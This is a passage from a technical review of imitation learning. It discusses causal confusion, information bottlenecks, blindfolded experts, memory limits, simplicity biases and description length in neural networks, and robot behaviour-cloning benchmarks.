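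Hiding the entire past prevents copying, but it also hides useful information such as the speed of other cars. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) describes a milder remedy, which hides the car's past positions in half of the training examples. Wen and colleagues instead train the policy against an adversary, a second network that learns to predict the previous action from the policy's internal representation. The adversary also receives the correct next action, so the policy has to remove only the information about the previous action that the next action doesn't already reveal. This improved performance in several tasks. The method needs no data beyond the demonstrations, but it relies on the designer already knowing which information is misleading.

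### The information bottleneck

Wen and colleagues also add an information bottleneck, which penalises the policy for keeping information about its input. If X is the input, Z the policy's internal representation and A the expert's action, training minimises

β·I(X; Z) − I(Z; A).

Here I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The representation should therefore discard as much of the input as possible while still predicting the action.

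The bottleneck measures a different kind of simplicity from description length. In the corridor example, all sixteen rules that fit the recording can pass on the same single bit, "stop" or "drive", in the four recorded states. The bottleneck therefore gives them all the same score, while the code based on readings favours the obstacle rule. Similarly, if a brake light predicts braking perfectly, a policy that relies on the light needs no more information than one that recognises the pedestrian. The penalty removes details that don't help to predict the action, but it can't remove a misleading input that does.

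In robotics, many details are of the harmless kind. *Rethinking Latent Redundancy in Behavior Cloning* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) combines features from camera images, joint positions and, in some tasks, written instructions. It uses a neural network to estimate how much of this information the policy's representation retains, and adds that estimate to the cloning loss. The method needs no information beyond the demonstrations. The paper tests it on 14 tasks from CortexBench and 40 from LIBERO, and reports consistent improvements across policy types and dataset sizes.

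Wang recommends compressing even small inputs such as joint positions, especially when there are few demonstrations. But if the compression penalty is too strong, the policy loses information it needs.

### Extra information about which inputs matter

*Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies de Haan's masks to a modern robot policy that predicts a short sequence of actions at a time. This version, Causal-ACT, masks features that an image network extracts from the camera picture. In the simulated task, one robot arm picks up a red cube and passes it to the other. Six irrelevant cubes always lay in the same places during training, and the researchers removed them for the test.

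With the irrelevant cubes present, the standard policy succeeded in 89 per cent of attempts and Causal-ACT in 96 per cent. Without the cubes, the rates fell to 23 per cent for the standard policy and 82 per cent for Causal-ACT. A randomly chosen mask gave 48 per cent without the cubes, so the search accounts for much of the gain. Keeping every feature gave only 2 per cent, perhaps because the network had never trained on the full set of features.

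Causal-ACT doesn't favour sparse policies. Each random mask keeps each of the 153,600 features with probability one half, so almost every mask used in training keeps between 76,000 and 77,600 of them. The search can try only a tiny fraction of the possible masks, so a successful mask may not identify the true causes. The search also uses rewards from trial episodes, which can reveal reliance on the irrelevant cubes only if that reliance lowers the reward in those episodes.

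Varying the demonstrations worked at least as well. When the irrelevant cubes changed colour and position across demonstrations and their number ranged evenly from one to six, the standard policy succeeded in 91 per cent of tests without these cubes. When every demonstration included all six, varying their colour and position raised success to only 34 per cent.

Another way to find the relevant inputs is to record where the expert looks. In *GABRIL* (2025), Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues tracked players' eyes during 1,160 minutes of play in 15 Atari games. They mapped where the player looked around the time of each frame. During training, a penalty pushes the network to be most active in those parts of the image. The table shows the average percentage improvement in score over ordinary behaviour cloning.

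| Method | Original games | Previous action shown on screen |
|---|---|---|
| GABRIL | 13.0 | 27.1 |
| Network that also predicts gaze | 5.2 | 12.8 |
| Dropout guided by gaze | 9.6 | 17.9 |
| GABRIL with dropout guided by gaze | 22.7 | 32.7 |

Using gaze data reduced causal confusion but didn't eliminate it. In the game Qbert, showing the policy the previous action cut the score of ordinary cloning by 58 per cent and GABRIL's by 37 per cent. In a driving simulator, GABRIL improved on cloning by about 8 per cent on both familiar and new routes. In two Atari games, GABRIL still worked reasonably well when only 20 per cent of the data included gaze. The trained policy doesn't need eye tracking. Banayeeanzade and colleagues did not design the method to stop a policy from inferring and copying past actions, since gaze shows where to look but not which moments to ignore.

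People can also tell the robot which parts of a scene matter. In *CIVIL* (2025), Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues let teachers attach markers to relevant objects and describe their actions in words. For example, a teacher might mark a coffee cup so that the robot learns to reach for the cup, rather than for a spot beside the bowl that always stood next to the cup. In their user study, people needed fewer demonstrations and less total time to train the robot this way.

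| Method | Information used besides the demonstrations |
|---|---|
| De Haan and colleagues' masks | Rewards from trial episodes, or answers from the expert |
| Wen and colleagues' adversary | Knowledge that the previous action is misleading |
| Causal-ACT | Rewards from trial episodes |
| GABRIL | Eye tracking during training |
| CIVIL | Markers and spoken explanations during training |

A designer who already knows which variables affect which others can choose the policy's inputs without running trials. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a test for choosing them, based on a causal diagram. In its simulation, cloning from the inputs that passed the test matched the expert's performance. In practice, the expert may also use information that the imitator can't see, and *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) warns that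 several such problems often occur together.

### Withholding information from the expert

*Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues, 2025) hides information from the demonstrator and lets the learner see everything. An expert who can see a whole maze walks straight to the goal, but one who sees only the nearby corridors has to explore, and much the same way of exploring works in many mazes.

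Their bound covers m demonstrated tasks with n demonstrations of each. Ignoring constants, the average regret compared with the best policy for each task is at most

R·H·(e + √(I·|A|·ln(|A|/δ)/m) + ln(|Π|m/δ)/n).

As before, R is the largest total reward, H the horizon, |A| the number of actions, |Π| the number of candidate policies and δ the allowed chance of failure. The term e covers imperfect training and the expert's departures from the best policy. I is the mutual information between the task and what the expert keeps in mind when acting. Halving I reduces the square-root term as much as doubling the number of tasks does. Zisselman and colleagues treat a blindfolded expert's departures from the best policy as losing no reward if the expert still completes the task and only completion earns a reward.

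The bound predicts the direction of the effect but not its size. Ignoring constants, with four actions, 200 mazes, a limit of 500 steps and 95 per cent confidence, the square-root term alone exceeds the maximum possible regret unless I is below about 0.00005.

In the maze experiment, a mouse had to find a piece of cheese. People played with either the full view or only the mouse's immediate surroundings visible, but the recordings always contained the full view. The same kind of network, with an internal memory, then learned from each set of recordings. The first three rows of the table use 100 training mazes. The last row comes from an earlier study that used 200 training mazes and a program as the expert. The highest possible score is 10.

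| Expert | Demonstrations | Total steps | Score in new mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full view | 2,000 | 57,166 | 3.35 |
| Full view, more data | 4,608 | 115,290 | 3.65 |
| Blindfolded | 2,000 | 103,238 | 6.37 |
| Program with full view | 15,385 | 1,000,000 | 4.46 |

Blindfolded demonstrations are longer, but the second row shows that extra steps can't explain most of the benefit. In Heist, a harder maze game with keys and locks, cloning the blindfolded expert also gave higher scores on new levels.

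The other experiment used a real robot arm to insert pegs into matching holes. Software masked the hole in the expert's camera view, so the expert had to feel for the right angle. After training on square and star-shaped pegs, the robot that learned from ordinary demonstrations inserted a plus-shaped peg in 20 per cent of attempts and an elliptical one in 17 per cent. With demonstrations from blindfolded experts, success rose to 100 and 96 per cent. Each robot learned from the same number of demonstrations, but the blindfolded experts' demonstrations averaged more steps.

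Visual noise also worked in place of a mask, as long as it wasn't too strong. Moderate noise gave success rates of 96 and 79 per cent on the two new shapes. The strongest noise gave 21 and 54 per cent, and the experts succeeded in only 58 per cent of their attempts.

Blindfolded behaviour depends less on the particular task, but it doesn't necessarily take fewer bits to describe. The shortest route to the cheese depends heavily on the maze, yet a short search program can find it. A long, arbitrary sequence of moves that ignores the maze contains no information about the task but takes many bits to write down. An explorer also has to remember where it has been, so its program may be longer than the search program.

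The blindfold may nevertheless change which policy has the shortest description for a network that can't easily plan routes. Such a network might imitate the fully informed expert by storing a separate route for each training maze, whereas a single method of exploring could account for the blindfolded demonstrations in all of them. This would explain why cloning the fully informed expert worked in the training mazes and failed in new ones. Zisselman and colleagues did not measure the description length of either policy.

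### The least memory an imitator needs

Memory lets an imitator explore, but also lets it copy its previous action. In *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation Under Partial Observability*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) work out the least memory needed to reproduce a given expert. Reproducing a driver who brakes whenever a visible traffic light is red takes no memory, while copying the last action takes one bit. A strict limit on memory would therefore prevent copying here, unless the current image reveals the last action, as a brake light does.

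In the main example, a robot briefly sees which side of an object to grasp and which of two slots to put it in, and then waits. Neither fact affects what the expert does during the wait, but the robot still has to remember both, which takes two bits. After the grasp it needs one bit, and after placing the object it needs none. If the slot will be visible again before the robot has to choose, it doesn't need to remember the slot.

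To find the minimum memory in general, Li and colleagues compare pairs of histories, where a history is everything the agent has seen and done so far. Two histories are compatible if the current observation and the expert's behaviour are the same in both, and remain the same after every continuation that could follow both. A continuation that could follow only one of them doesn't count, because the policy can already distinguish the two from its observations. Compatibility is transitive if two histories compatible with a third are always compatible with each other. When it is, the policy can use one memory state for each group of compatible histories, and no policy that reproduces the expert exactly can use less memory. Otherwise, finding the minimum requires a search, which is practical only for small problems.

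The minimum memory a policy needs depends on the expert's behaviour, not on how complicated the world is. In one task, an object had one of up to 512 hidden masses, which changed how the arm moved but not what the expert did. The minimum during the grasp was zero bits, and trained policies used at most 0.1 bits. In another task, the minimum stayed at two bits while the information in the history grew from six bits to ten, and the policies used about two.

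But a small memory was often hard to learn. With camera images and a long wait, policies trained in the ordinary way with a penalty on memory retained the necessary information in one of 16 runs. They retained it in 13 of 16 when the memory was also trained to predict future expert actions and this extra objective was then phased out.

Increasing the penalty could also make the policy worse. In the grasping task, the policy needed one bit of information after the grasp but kept 1.38 bits. A stronger penalty reduced this to 1.26 bits, but the success rate fell from 97 to 70 per cent.

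One task required the policy to remember three bits, which eight memory states can hold in principle, but none of 24 runs with eight states learned to retain the necessary information. 15 runs succeeded with 16 states, and 23 succeeded with 24 states. The successful runs still used only about three bits, so the extra states made training more reliable without making the policy store much more information.

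## The preference for simple functions inside neural networks

Most imitators are neural networks, and engineers usually train them without a penalty on description length. The networks may favour simple functions anyway, which would help explain why Foster and colleagues' Walker2d imitator needed so few demonstrations relative to its number of weights.

### Drawing networks at random

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues measured this preference before any training. They used functions with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. Seven inputs have 128 combinations, so a string of 128 zeros and ones describes such a function completely, and there are 2^128 functions, or about 3 × 10^38. For each measurement, the researchers did the following:

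1. They drew the weights of a network with ten layers of 40 units at random from a normal distribution.
2. They recorded the network's output for all 128 inputs.
3. They estimated the complexity K of the resulting function by how well a Lempel-Ziv method, the kind behind zip files, compresses its 128-bit string.

They repeated this 10^8 times. If all functions were equally likely, the same one would almost certainly never have come up twice. Instead, a few simple functions appeared very often, and the probability P(f) of a function f stayed below a limit that falls exponentially with its complexity:

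P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where a and b depend on the network but not on the function. This resembles a simplicity prior, although nobody designed it. Because it is only an upper limit, it allows some simple functions to be rare too.

The limit comes from a general argument about maps from many inputs to fewer outputs. It shows that if such a map favours some outputs, it favours simple ones, but not why a neural network should favour any. In *Neural Networks Are a priori Biased Towards Boolean Functions with Low Entropy*, Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) prove that the simplest network, a single unit that outputs 1 when a weighted sum of its inputs is positive, has such a preference.

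When a unit has two inputs and its second weight is larger in magnitude than its first, the signs of the weights determine how many of the four input combinations make it output 1. The number is three if both weights are positive, two if only the second is, one if only the first is, and zero if neither is. Random weights make these four cases equally likely. With n inputs, each of the 2^n sign patterns likewise gives a different number of 1s, so every number from 0 to 2^n − 1 is equally likely.

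With seven inputs, the function that always outputs 0 therefore has a probability of 1/128, compared with 1 in 3 × 10^38 if all functions were equally likely. Seven functions output 1 exactly once, and they share another 1/128. When the number of 1s is near the middle of its range, many more functions share the same probability. So the functions that nearly always give the same output are individually the most likely, and they have short descriptions. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues also prove that in very wide networks this tendency grows with each added layer of a common type.

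For a policy, this means preferring to take the same action in almost every state. That preference fits a driver who rarely brakes, but it doesn't help the imitator learn when to brake.

### Enough preference to offset the complex functions

The number of functions of complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. The chance that a random network computes some function of complexity K is the number of such functions multiplied by the probability of each. If each has a probability proportional to 2^(−K), the two factors cancel and all levels of complexity are about equally likely. If the preference for simple functions is slightly weaker, with probabilities proportional to 2^(−0.9K), the product grows as 2^(0.1K). A random network is then about 1,000 times more likely to compute a function of complexity 120 than one of complexity 20.

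Mingard, Rees and colleagues found that the factors nearly cancelled when the random weights had a standard deviation of 1. They then raised the standard deviation to 8, which puts this type of network in a chaotic regime, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. The simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as an average function, but they would have had to be roughly 10^36 times as likely to offset the greater number of complex functions, so most random networks computed complex functions.

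The researchers trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picks one uniformly at random does no better than guessing. The networks that started with a standard deviation of 1 made far fewer errors on simple target functions than the chaotic networks did. They typically learned functions simpler than the target, while the chaotic networks learned functions more complex than it. The difference in errors shrank as the target became more complex, and both kinds did badly on very complex targets.

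Most earlier researchers had observed the preference but could not change it much. Here the layers, the training algorithm and the data stayed the same, which makes it more likely that the preference itself caused the better results. Fully connected networks trained on 1,000 images of handwritten digits or 5,000 small photographs also did worse when they started deeper in the chaotic regime. For images, however, the researchers could only estimate the complexity of random networks, not the probability of each function.

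The researchers also ran a test that bears on whether an explicit simplicity preference would add anything. They trained on 100 inputs and discarded every solution above a chosen complexity. The best limit was the complexity of the target, since a lower one usually prevented a perfect fit. Raising the limit further increased the error of the learner that chose uniformly, in proportion to the limit, as the Occam bound predicts, but made little difference to the networks with the strong built-in preference. Adding a complexity limit to such a network may therefore help little.

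### Small training sets and the training algorithm

The measured probabilities can replace description lengths in the Occam bound. Suppose a learner draws random networks until one fits the data. If the target function has probability p, the learner needs about 1/p draws on average to draw it, so it considers roughly 1/p functions. The number of examples it needs then grows with log(1/p), however many weights the network has. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes this argument and tests whether networks trained in the usual way resemble randomly drawn ones.

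Earlier experiments disagreed about whether randomly drawn networks that fit the training data do as well on new examples as networks trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The random networks did worse with up to 32 training examples, but with large training sets, typical networks that fit the data often did as well as trained ones or better. Pakman and colleagues studied training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images, using networks of 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either 1 or −1. Drawing networks of this size until one fits would take too long, so they used a random walk that flips a few weights at a time to estimate how many networks reach each combination of training and test accuracy.

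The advantage of gradient descent generally shrank as the training set grew. For very small training sets, good performance therefore depends more on the training algorithm than on random networks' preference for simple functions. It isn't obvious whether imitation counts as training on a small set, because a few demonstrations can contain thousands of pairs, many of them nearly identical.

The training algorithm also determines whether a poor starting point matters. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, trained image classifiers from random weights at 25 scales. The table shows the gap in average test accuracy between the best and worst scales, with batches of 128 images.

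| Training method | Difference in test accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent with small steps | 26.5 |
| Adam, a method that adapts the step size for each weight | 4.3 |
| Gradient descent with larger steps and a penalty on squared weights | 0.3 |
| Well-tuned gradient descent with momentum, weight decay and altered copies of the images | 0.0 |

The last two rows come from tests with fewer scales. With plain gradient descent, every network fitted at least 99.5 per cent of its training data, but test accuracy ranged from 85.0 per cent at the smallest scale to 58.6 per cent at the largest. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 made almost no difference.

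Ordinary training methods may therefore prevent most of the damage from chaotic starting weights. A preference for simplicity may remain when they are used. In the last row, every scale led to about 94 per cent accuracy, so the training procedure evidently supplies a useful preference of its own. Das and colleagues did not measure the complexity of the trained networks, but two of the methods that helped most keep the weights small, and small weights are themselves linked to short programs.

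### Weight norm and program length

Weight decay works much like a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, relates that sum to the length of a program. Let N be the sum of the squared weights divided by δ², where δ is the smallest non-zero size that a stored weight can have. The theorem states that the smallest N among all networks that compute a function f satisfies

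N_min ~ K(f) / log₂ K(f),

where K(f) is the Kolmogorov complexity of f and the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows. If the formula were already accurate at a million bits, a function of that complexity would need about 50,000 weights of the smallest size.

The proof converts networks into programs and programs into networks. Each non-zero weight adds at least 1 to N, so a network has at most N of them. A program can reproduce the network by listing the positions of these weights, which takes about log₂ N bits each, or N log₂ N in total. To convert a program into a network, a large, mostly zero matrix of weights can store the program in the positions of its non-zero entries. A small circuit reads the program from the matrix, and another part of the network runs it. Each non-zero weight then carries about log₂ K(f) bits. Nearly all the information is in which weights are non-zero,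 so the result is closely related to sparsity.

The theorem applies to transformers with fixed-precision weights that run the same block of layers repeatedly with a growing memory, which lets them carry out any computation. It doesn't cover most policies, which are networks that run a fixed number of layers per action. It also concerns the best possible network of any size and doesn't show whether training finds that network. The norm of a trained network gives only an upper limit on the complexity of its function, because another network might compute the same function with smaller weights. Foster and colleagues' use of weight norms as a proxy for the expert's complexity is therefore still open to the earlier objection.

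Musat derives a version of the Occam bound that replaces the description length with N log₂ N plus a multiple of N. For a network with N = 50,000, the first term alone requires nearly 8 million independent examples to guarantee an error below 10 per cent. A small norm is therefore good evidence of a short description only relative to the very large number of functions the network could compute.

The theorem doesn't explain the experiments with random weights either. Musat considers networks of growing size whose weights are drawn independently at random. If the expected number of non-zero weights grows without limit, the probability that the weights have a small norm goes to zero. If that number stays finite, almost none of the networks ever produce any output. A typical random network is therefore very different from the smallest network that computes the same function. Musat leaves open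 whether random weights in such networks can produce a sensible prior over programs.

### Description length from a training run

Writing out the weights gives a very long description, and finding the shortest one is impossible in general. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, instead calculate a description length from the training run. Imagine that a sender has to transmit the labels of a set of images to a receiver who already has the images and the training program. They divide the labels into blocks and proceed as follows:

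1. The sender transmits the first block with a code that treats all labels as equally likely, at 3.3 bits per label if there are ten classes.
2. Both train the same network on the labels sent so far.
3. The sender encodes the next block using the network's predictions, so labels that the network predicts well take few bits.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until no labels remain.

At the end, the receiver can train on all the labels and obtain the same network as the sender. The message has therefore conveyed the network as well as the labels, without listing any weights. To isolate the network's share, the researchers subtract the number of bits the labels would take if the finished network encoded them:

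extra length = (bits sent block by block) − (bits needed with the finished network).

They call this the prequential regret, though it does not measure lost reward. They prove that, on average, it is at least the description length of the trained weights, in a code based on how often training produces each set of weights from those images. If training is random, the result holds for the part of the description that depends on the labels.

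The proof assumes that weights have finite precision and that the network almost fits its training labels. More exactly, the probability that the trained network gives to all the training labels must be at least the probability of those labels given only the images and the trained weights. This condition fails if the network underfits or if the weights almost completely reveal the labels. The researchers can't check it directly for real networks.

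They tested the measure on 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and 99 trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The networks differed in depth, batch size, weight decay and other settings. On CIFAR-10, the extra length correlated at 0.92 with the difference between test and training error, while an earlier estimate of how much information the weights contain about the training data correlated at 0.08. On CIFAR-100, the correlation for the extra length was also above 0.9. However, three networks that barely fitted their training data had a negative extra length, and a description length can't be negative.

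The high correlation is partly expected, because every block after the first tests the network on labels it has not trained on yet. The extra length is therefore close to a sum of test-versus-training differences at many training set sizes. A network has a low total if it predicts well after few examples, so the measure reflects sample efficiency and is not an independent cause of it. It can still be useful because it needs no separate test data.

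The paper also uses the description length to bound test error when a fixed pool of m + n examples is split at random into m for training and n for testing. However, the bound does not rule out any level of test error, so the correlation is stronger evidence. The proof adds the length needed to describe which examples were in the training set, and there are C(m + n, m) possible splits. If a network fits every training example and gets every test example wrong, the chance that a random split puts exactly the wrong ones in the test set is 1/C(m + n, m). The bound only rules out events with a probability below δ/2 times that number, where δ is the allowed probability of failure, so it permits a test error of 100 per cent however small the extra length is.

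### From labels to actions

All these studies concern predictions on independent examples, whereas a policy's mistakes change the states it reaches afterwards. If a policy errs on 0.5 per cent of the expert's state-action pairs and the errors are independent, about 63 per cent of 200-step episodes contain at least one error. If the errors all fall in a few episodes, the share could be as low as 0.5 per cent. Policies with the same accuracy on pairs can therefore have very different regret.

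The results could carry over if each complete demonstration counts as one example, as in the Occam bound. The probabilities that a random network gives to functions could serve as the prior. For a deterministic expert, the bound would then guarantee low regret on the original task under these conditions:

- The demonstrations are independent of one another.
- The expert's policy is among the functions that the untrained network gives a fairly high probability.
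- Training finds a function that fits every step of every demonstration and also has a fairly high probability.

Nobody has measured these probabilities for a realistic policy. Seven binary inputs have 128 combinations, but there are far too many possible camera images to list. Robot actions are also usually continuous, so an exact fit is rarely possible.

If the policy fits the demonstrations only approximately, or the surroundings change, its behaviour in unrecorded states also matters. The network's preference would then have to favour functions that are right in those states. De Haan and colleagues studied the mistake of copying the expert's previous action. Such copying is a simple function, so a stronger built-in preference for simplicity could make the mistake more likely.

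### Programs that adapt a pretrained model

The networks above start from random weights, but engineers now often start from a model pretrained on a large and varied collection of data. This changes which policies count as simple. A program that translates a sentence into French is short if it can call a model that can already translate into French, and enormous otherwise. Ebtekar and colleagues propose choosing the description language according to what the learner already has, and starting from a pretrained model is a practical case of this.

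Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, make this measurable. The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a language model acquires nearly all its knowledge in pretraining, and that later training mostly teaches it which style or format to use. Let θ be the model's weights, T a task and s the score to reach. The complexity of the task given the model is

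C(T, s | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least s on T when it can use θ.

According to the hypothesis, a short program that can use the model is enough for many tasks that would otherwise need a long one.

The study used three models, SmolLM3 with 3 billion weights and Olmo3 with 7 and 32 billion, and three tasks: school mathematics problems, translation from English to French, and instructions with checkable rules such as "use only lowercase". To estimate the complexity of each task, the researchers built many programs and recorded the length and score of each. They used three main methods:

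- A program can put a few worked examples in the model's prompt. These programs were usually the shortest and brought modest gains.
- It can contain a compressed set of training examples and train the model on them before answering. This worked best at medium lengths.
- It can contain extra weights, called an adapter, that modify the model. These programs were the longest.

The length of a program is the size of its Python script plus the data or weights it contains. The model compresses the examples, so text it already predicts well takes few bits. The length excludes standard software libraries and the work of finding the program, including any examples used to train an adapter.

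The pretrained models initially scored between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent on the mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised the largest model's score to 72.2 per cent. The script alone takes between about 2,100 and 8,400 bits, depending on the method, so much of this program is ordinary code. A 151-kilobyte program raised the score to 78.4 per cent. In translation, a program of 3,992 bits raised the 7-billion-weight model's score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a scale that measures overlap with a human translation. The best scores on instruction following required programs of a little over 1.25 megabytes.

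Reaching the highest score can take a much larger program. SmolLM3 reached its best mathematics score only with a program of about 6 gigabytes, roughly the size of the model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore make the score part of the definition, so they can accept both that a few examples can help greatly and that more training continues to improve performance.

They then compared the same models at three stages: with random weights, after pretraining, and after post-training, in which developers train the model further on instructions and solved problems. The table gives the results for Olmo3 with 7 billion weights.

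| | Mathematics | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Best score from random weights | 1.1% | 26.6% |
| Best score after pretraining | 67.6% | 68.5% |
| Program length for that score after pretraining | 625 kilobytes | 3.1 megabytes |

After post-training, the models reached strong scores with programs under a kilobyte, and lengthening the programs beyond about 10,000 bits made little difference. However, post-training had included the training data for both tasks. The researchers also tested the models on translation and on judging whether one sentence follows from another, to separate the effect of having seen that data from a more general one.

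These measurements avoid one limitation of the image studies. A language model generates an answer piece by piece, and each piece becomes part of its next input, so the score for a complete answer includes the effect of early mistakes. But the score measures whether the answer is correct, not whether it agrees with a particular expert. As in Joshi and colleagues' work, a short program may achieve the goal without doing it the way the demonstrator did.

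### Few demonstrations for language models

Engineers can turn a pretrained model into a good instruction follower with about 1,000 examples, according to earlier work that Vergara-Browne and colleagues cite. The measured lengths of the adaptation programs are still far too long for the Occam bound to explain this.

A program that makes some mistakes in training needs a weaker form of the bound, in which the difference between training and test error is at most

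√((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

For the 4,358-bit program, about 151,000 examples are enough to keep this difference below ten percentage points with 95 per cent confidence. With 1,000 examples, the same guarantee holds only for a program of about 25 bits. If the designer fixes the script in advance, its bits no longer count, but even a few hundred bits of examples or settings would be too many for 1,000 examples. As with the earlier bounds, fewer examples may be enough in practice.

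For programs that contain their own training examples, the explanation is also partly backwards. If training on eight examples works, then "train on these eight examples" is a short program, so the program is short because few examples suffice. A short program that uses an adapter doesn't imply that few examples suffice, because the researchers trained their adapters on the full dataset, which for mathematics held 395,000 examples, and counted only the resulting weights toward the program's length.

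A more plausible account is that pretraining supplies most of the information before the model sees any demonstrations. SmolLM3 used about 32 terabytes of text in its main pretraining stage, and the 7-billion-weight Olmo3 used about 24. The demonstrations then only have to indicate which of the model's existing abilities to use. The comparison with random weights supports this, because the same methods and examples achieved almost nothing in mathematics without pretraining. It also suggests that the total amount of data hasn't fallen, only the share that has to come from an expert performing the task.

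The lengths are upper bounds. A 545-byte program proves that the task needs at most 545 bytes given the model, but failing to find a short program doesn't prove that none exists, because the methods may be unable to produce it. Length also doesn't include running time, so a short program could in principle generate its own practice problems and train the model on them for months. The pretrained model might therefore need far less than 625 kilobytes to reach its best score in mathematics, in which case post-training would reduce the length by less than it appears to.

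For the same reason, the researchers can't calculate how many bits pretraining contributes. This is the length of the shortest program without the model minus the length of the shortest program with it, and they could estimate only the second length. Comparing two tasks has a similar problem, since one measured program may be longer only because the search worked less well for that task.

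## Robot imitation in which larger and less smooth policies do better

Engineers who train robots by imitation often get better results from very large networks that overfit their demonstrations than from the small, smooth policies that a preference for simple functions might suggest. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, reproduced several such results with a simulated robot arm, which let them control the demonstrations and generate as many as they wanted.

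### Scripts that move like people

Researchers had mostly seen these effects with human demonstrations, which are expensive and hard to control. Scripted demonstrations are cheaper, but earlier scripts often moved the robot at the limits of its action range or added random noise to vary the recordings. Policies trained on such data didn't reliably show the effects.

Park and Levine suspected that the difference came from the structure of the demonstrations. People keep to narrow paths, follow plans that the current state doesn't reveal, and solve the same task in different ways. The new scripts mimic this by choosing random waypoints for each phase of a task, such as grasping or lifting, and joining them with a smooth curve. They also vary the speed, grip and strategy, and occasionally make a mistake and recover.

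The resulting benchmark, OCBench, has 28 tasks in five settings: moving blocks, opening and locking a drawer and a window, a puzzle with lights, the Tower of Hanoi, and bowling. One graphics processor can simulate up to 200,000 steps per second, so the researchers could train some policies on a continuous stream of new demonstrations and see whether a problem came from a shortage of data.

Most of the policies use flow matching. The network starts from random numbers and turns them into actions in small steps, predicting at each step how to change them. The flow loss is the squared error of these predictions. Because the starting numbers are random, the policy can produce different ways of doing a task instead of averaging them. Each output is an action chunk of 25 actions, or half a second of movement, which the robot carries out without new observations.

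### Overfitting and smaller datasets

In two of the tasks, the flow loss on held-out demonstrations reached a minimum and then kept rising, while the success rate generally held steady or improved. At the minimum, where an engineer might stop training, the success rate was well below its final level. Park and Levine cite a similar pattern on real robots in *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (2026), a project with more than 130,000 recorded episodes of 195 tasks.

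More data sometimes made the policy worse. When the task was to move one block, policies trained on 10,000 episodes succeeded more often than those trained on 50,000. In a task with a drawer and a window, 10,000 episodes were better than 30,000. The differences were small but statistically significant, with four independently drawn datasets of each size. The same script generated the smaller and larger datasets, whereas earlier researchers had suspected that their larger datasets differed in content.

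Park and Levine consider three explanations:

- **The flow loss is a poor measure of performance.** The squared distance between the policy's actions and the recorded ones tracks success better. However, it levelled off while success was still rising, and it doesn't fully explain why the smaller datasets won.
- **The network is too small for the larger dataset.** The researchers repeated the comparison with networks four times larger, with 540 million weights. The smaller datasets still won.
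- **An overfitted policy follows its nearest demonstration.** Copying one recorded movement closely may keep the robot near states that the expert visited, even if the objects are in slightly different places. Park and Levine have only indirect evidence for this.

The third explanation is incomplete, because a larger dataset should usually contain a closer demonstration to follow. It works only if the network also copies individual demonstrations less closely when there are more of them. This might happen because the network trains on each demonstration fewer times. With the benchmark's default settings, it trains on each recorded step roughly 300 times when there are 10,000 episodes of the one-block task, but only about 60 times when there are 50,000. Training longer on the larger dataset would test this.

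These results count against using the minimum description length rule to choose high-reward policies, because the rule guards against overfitting and the overfitted policies succeeded more often. But even the smaller datasets held 10,000 episodes, so the comparison doesn't show what happens with ten demonstrations.

### Network size and input scaling

On earlier synthetic benchmarks, networks with eight layers of 256 units, or about half a million weights, already reached the best performance. On OCBench tasks of similar difficulty, success kept improving up to eight layers of 8,192 units, or about half a billion weights. These policies received object positions directly, so the extra weights weren't needed to interpret camera images.

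Flow matching itself might require large networks, so Park and Levine also trained a policy that encodes each chunk as four tokens and predicts them one after another. Small networks did better with tokens than with flow matching, but success still increased with network size. The remaining explanation is that human-like behaviour is hard to imitate.

The benchmark's "lite" tasks fit this explanation. They have simpler scripts and episodes about ten times shorter, and networks with roughly a sixteenth of the weights can learn them. However, the scripts and the episode length changed together, so the lite tasks don't show which one matters.

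The scale of the inputs also affected success, even with a continuous stream of new data. Park and Levine compared hand-chosen scales with standardised ones, and then multiplied the standardised position coordinates by 0.1 or 10. All four versions contain the same information, and the policies trained on them had almost identical losses on the demonstrations, but their success rates differed greatly.

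To find out why, the researchers used the script to make a new plan from states that each policy reached, and measured the error between the policy's action and the script's. This error tracked success more closely than the error on held-out demonstrations did. The policies acted similarly in the states the expert visited but differently elsewhere.

Rescaling an input changes which functions a network can compute with small weights, and therefore which ones training is likely to find. The network can still compute the same functions overall, because its first layer can undo the rescaling. The choice of scale thus acts somewhat like the choice of code for a simplicity prior. It favours some of the policies that fit the demonstrations, and more demonstrations of the same kind don't remove this effect.

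### A lower bound for smooth policies

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that small differences outside the states the expert visits can make the error grow exponentially with the horizon, even when the expert and the environment are well behaved.

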